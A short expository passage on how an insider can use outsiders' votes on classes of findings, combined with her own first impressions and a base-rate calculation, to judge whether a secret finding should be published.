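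When a finding fits none of the classes outsiders have voted on, an insider can still use those votes to imagine more reliably how they would vote on it. Unlike polls about published papers, votes on classes can cover findings that would stay secret, and the voters don't know how any case turned out. Suppose outsiders have voted to publish only one in ten of the classes most like the new finding, and the insider's first impressions match informed votes 75% of the time. Even if her first impression is that they would approve publication, the calculation used earlier for polls puts the chance of approval at only 25%, so she should keep the finding to herself.
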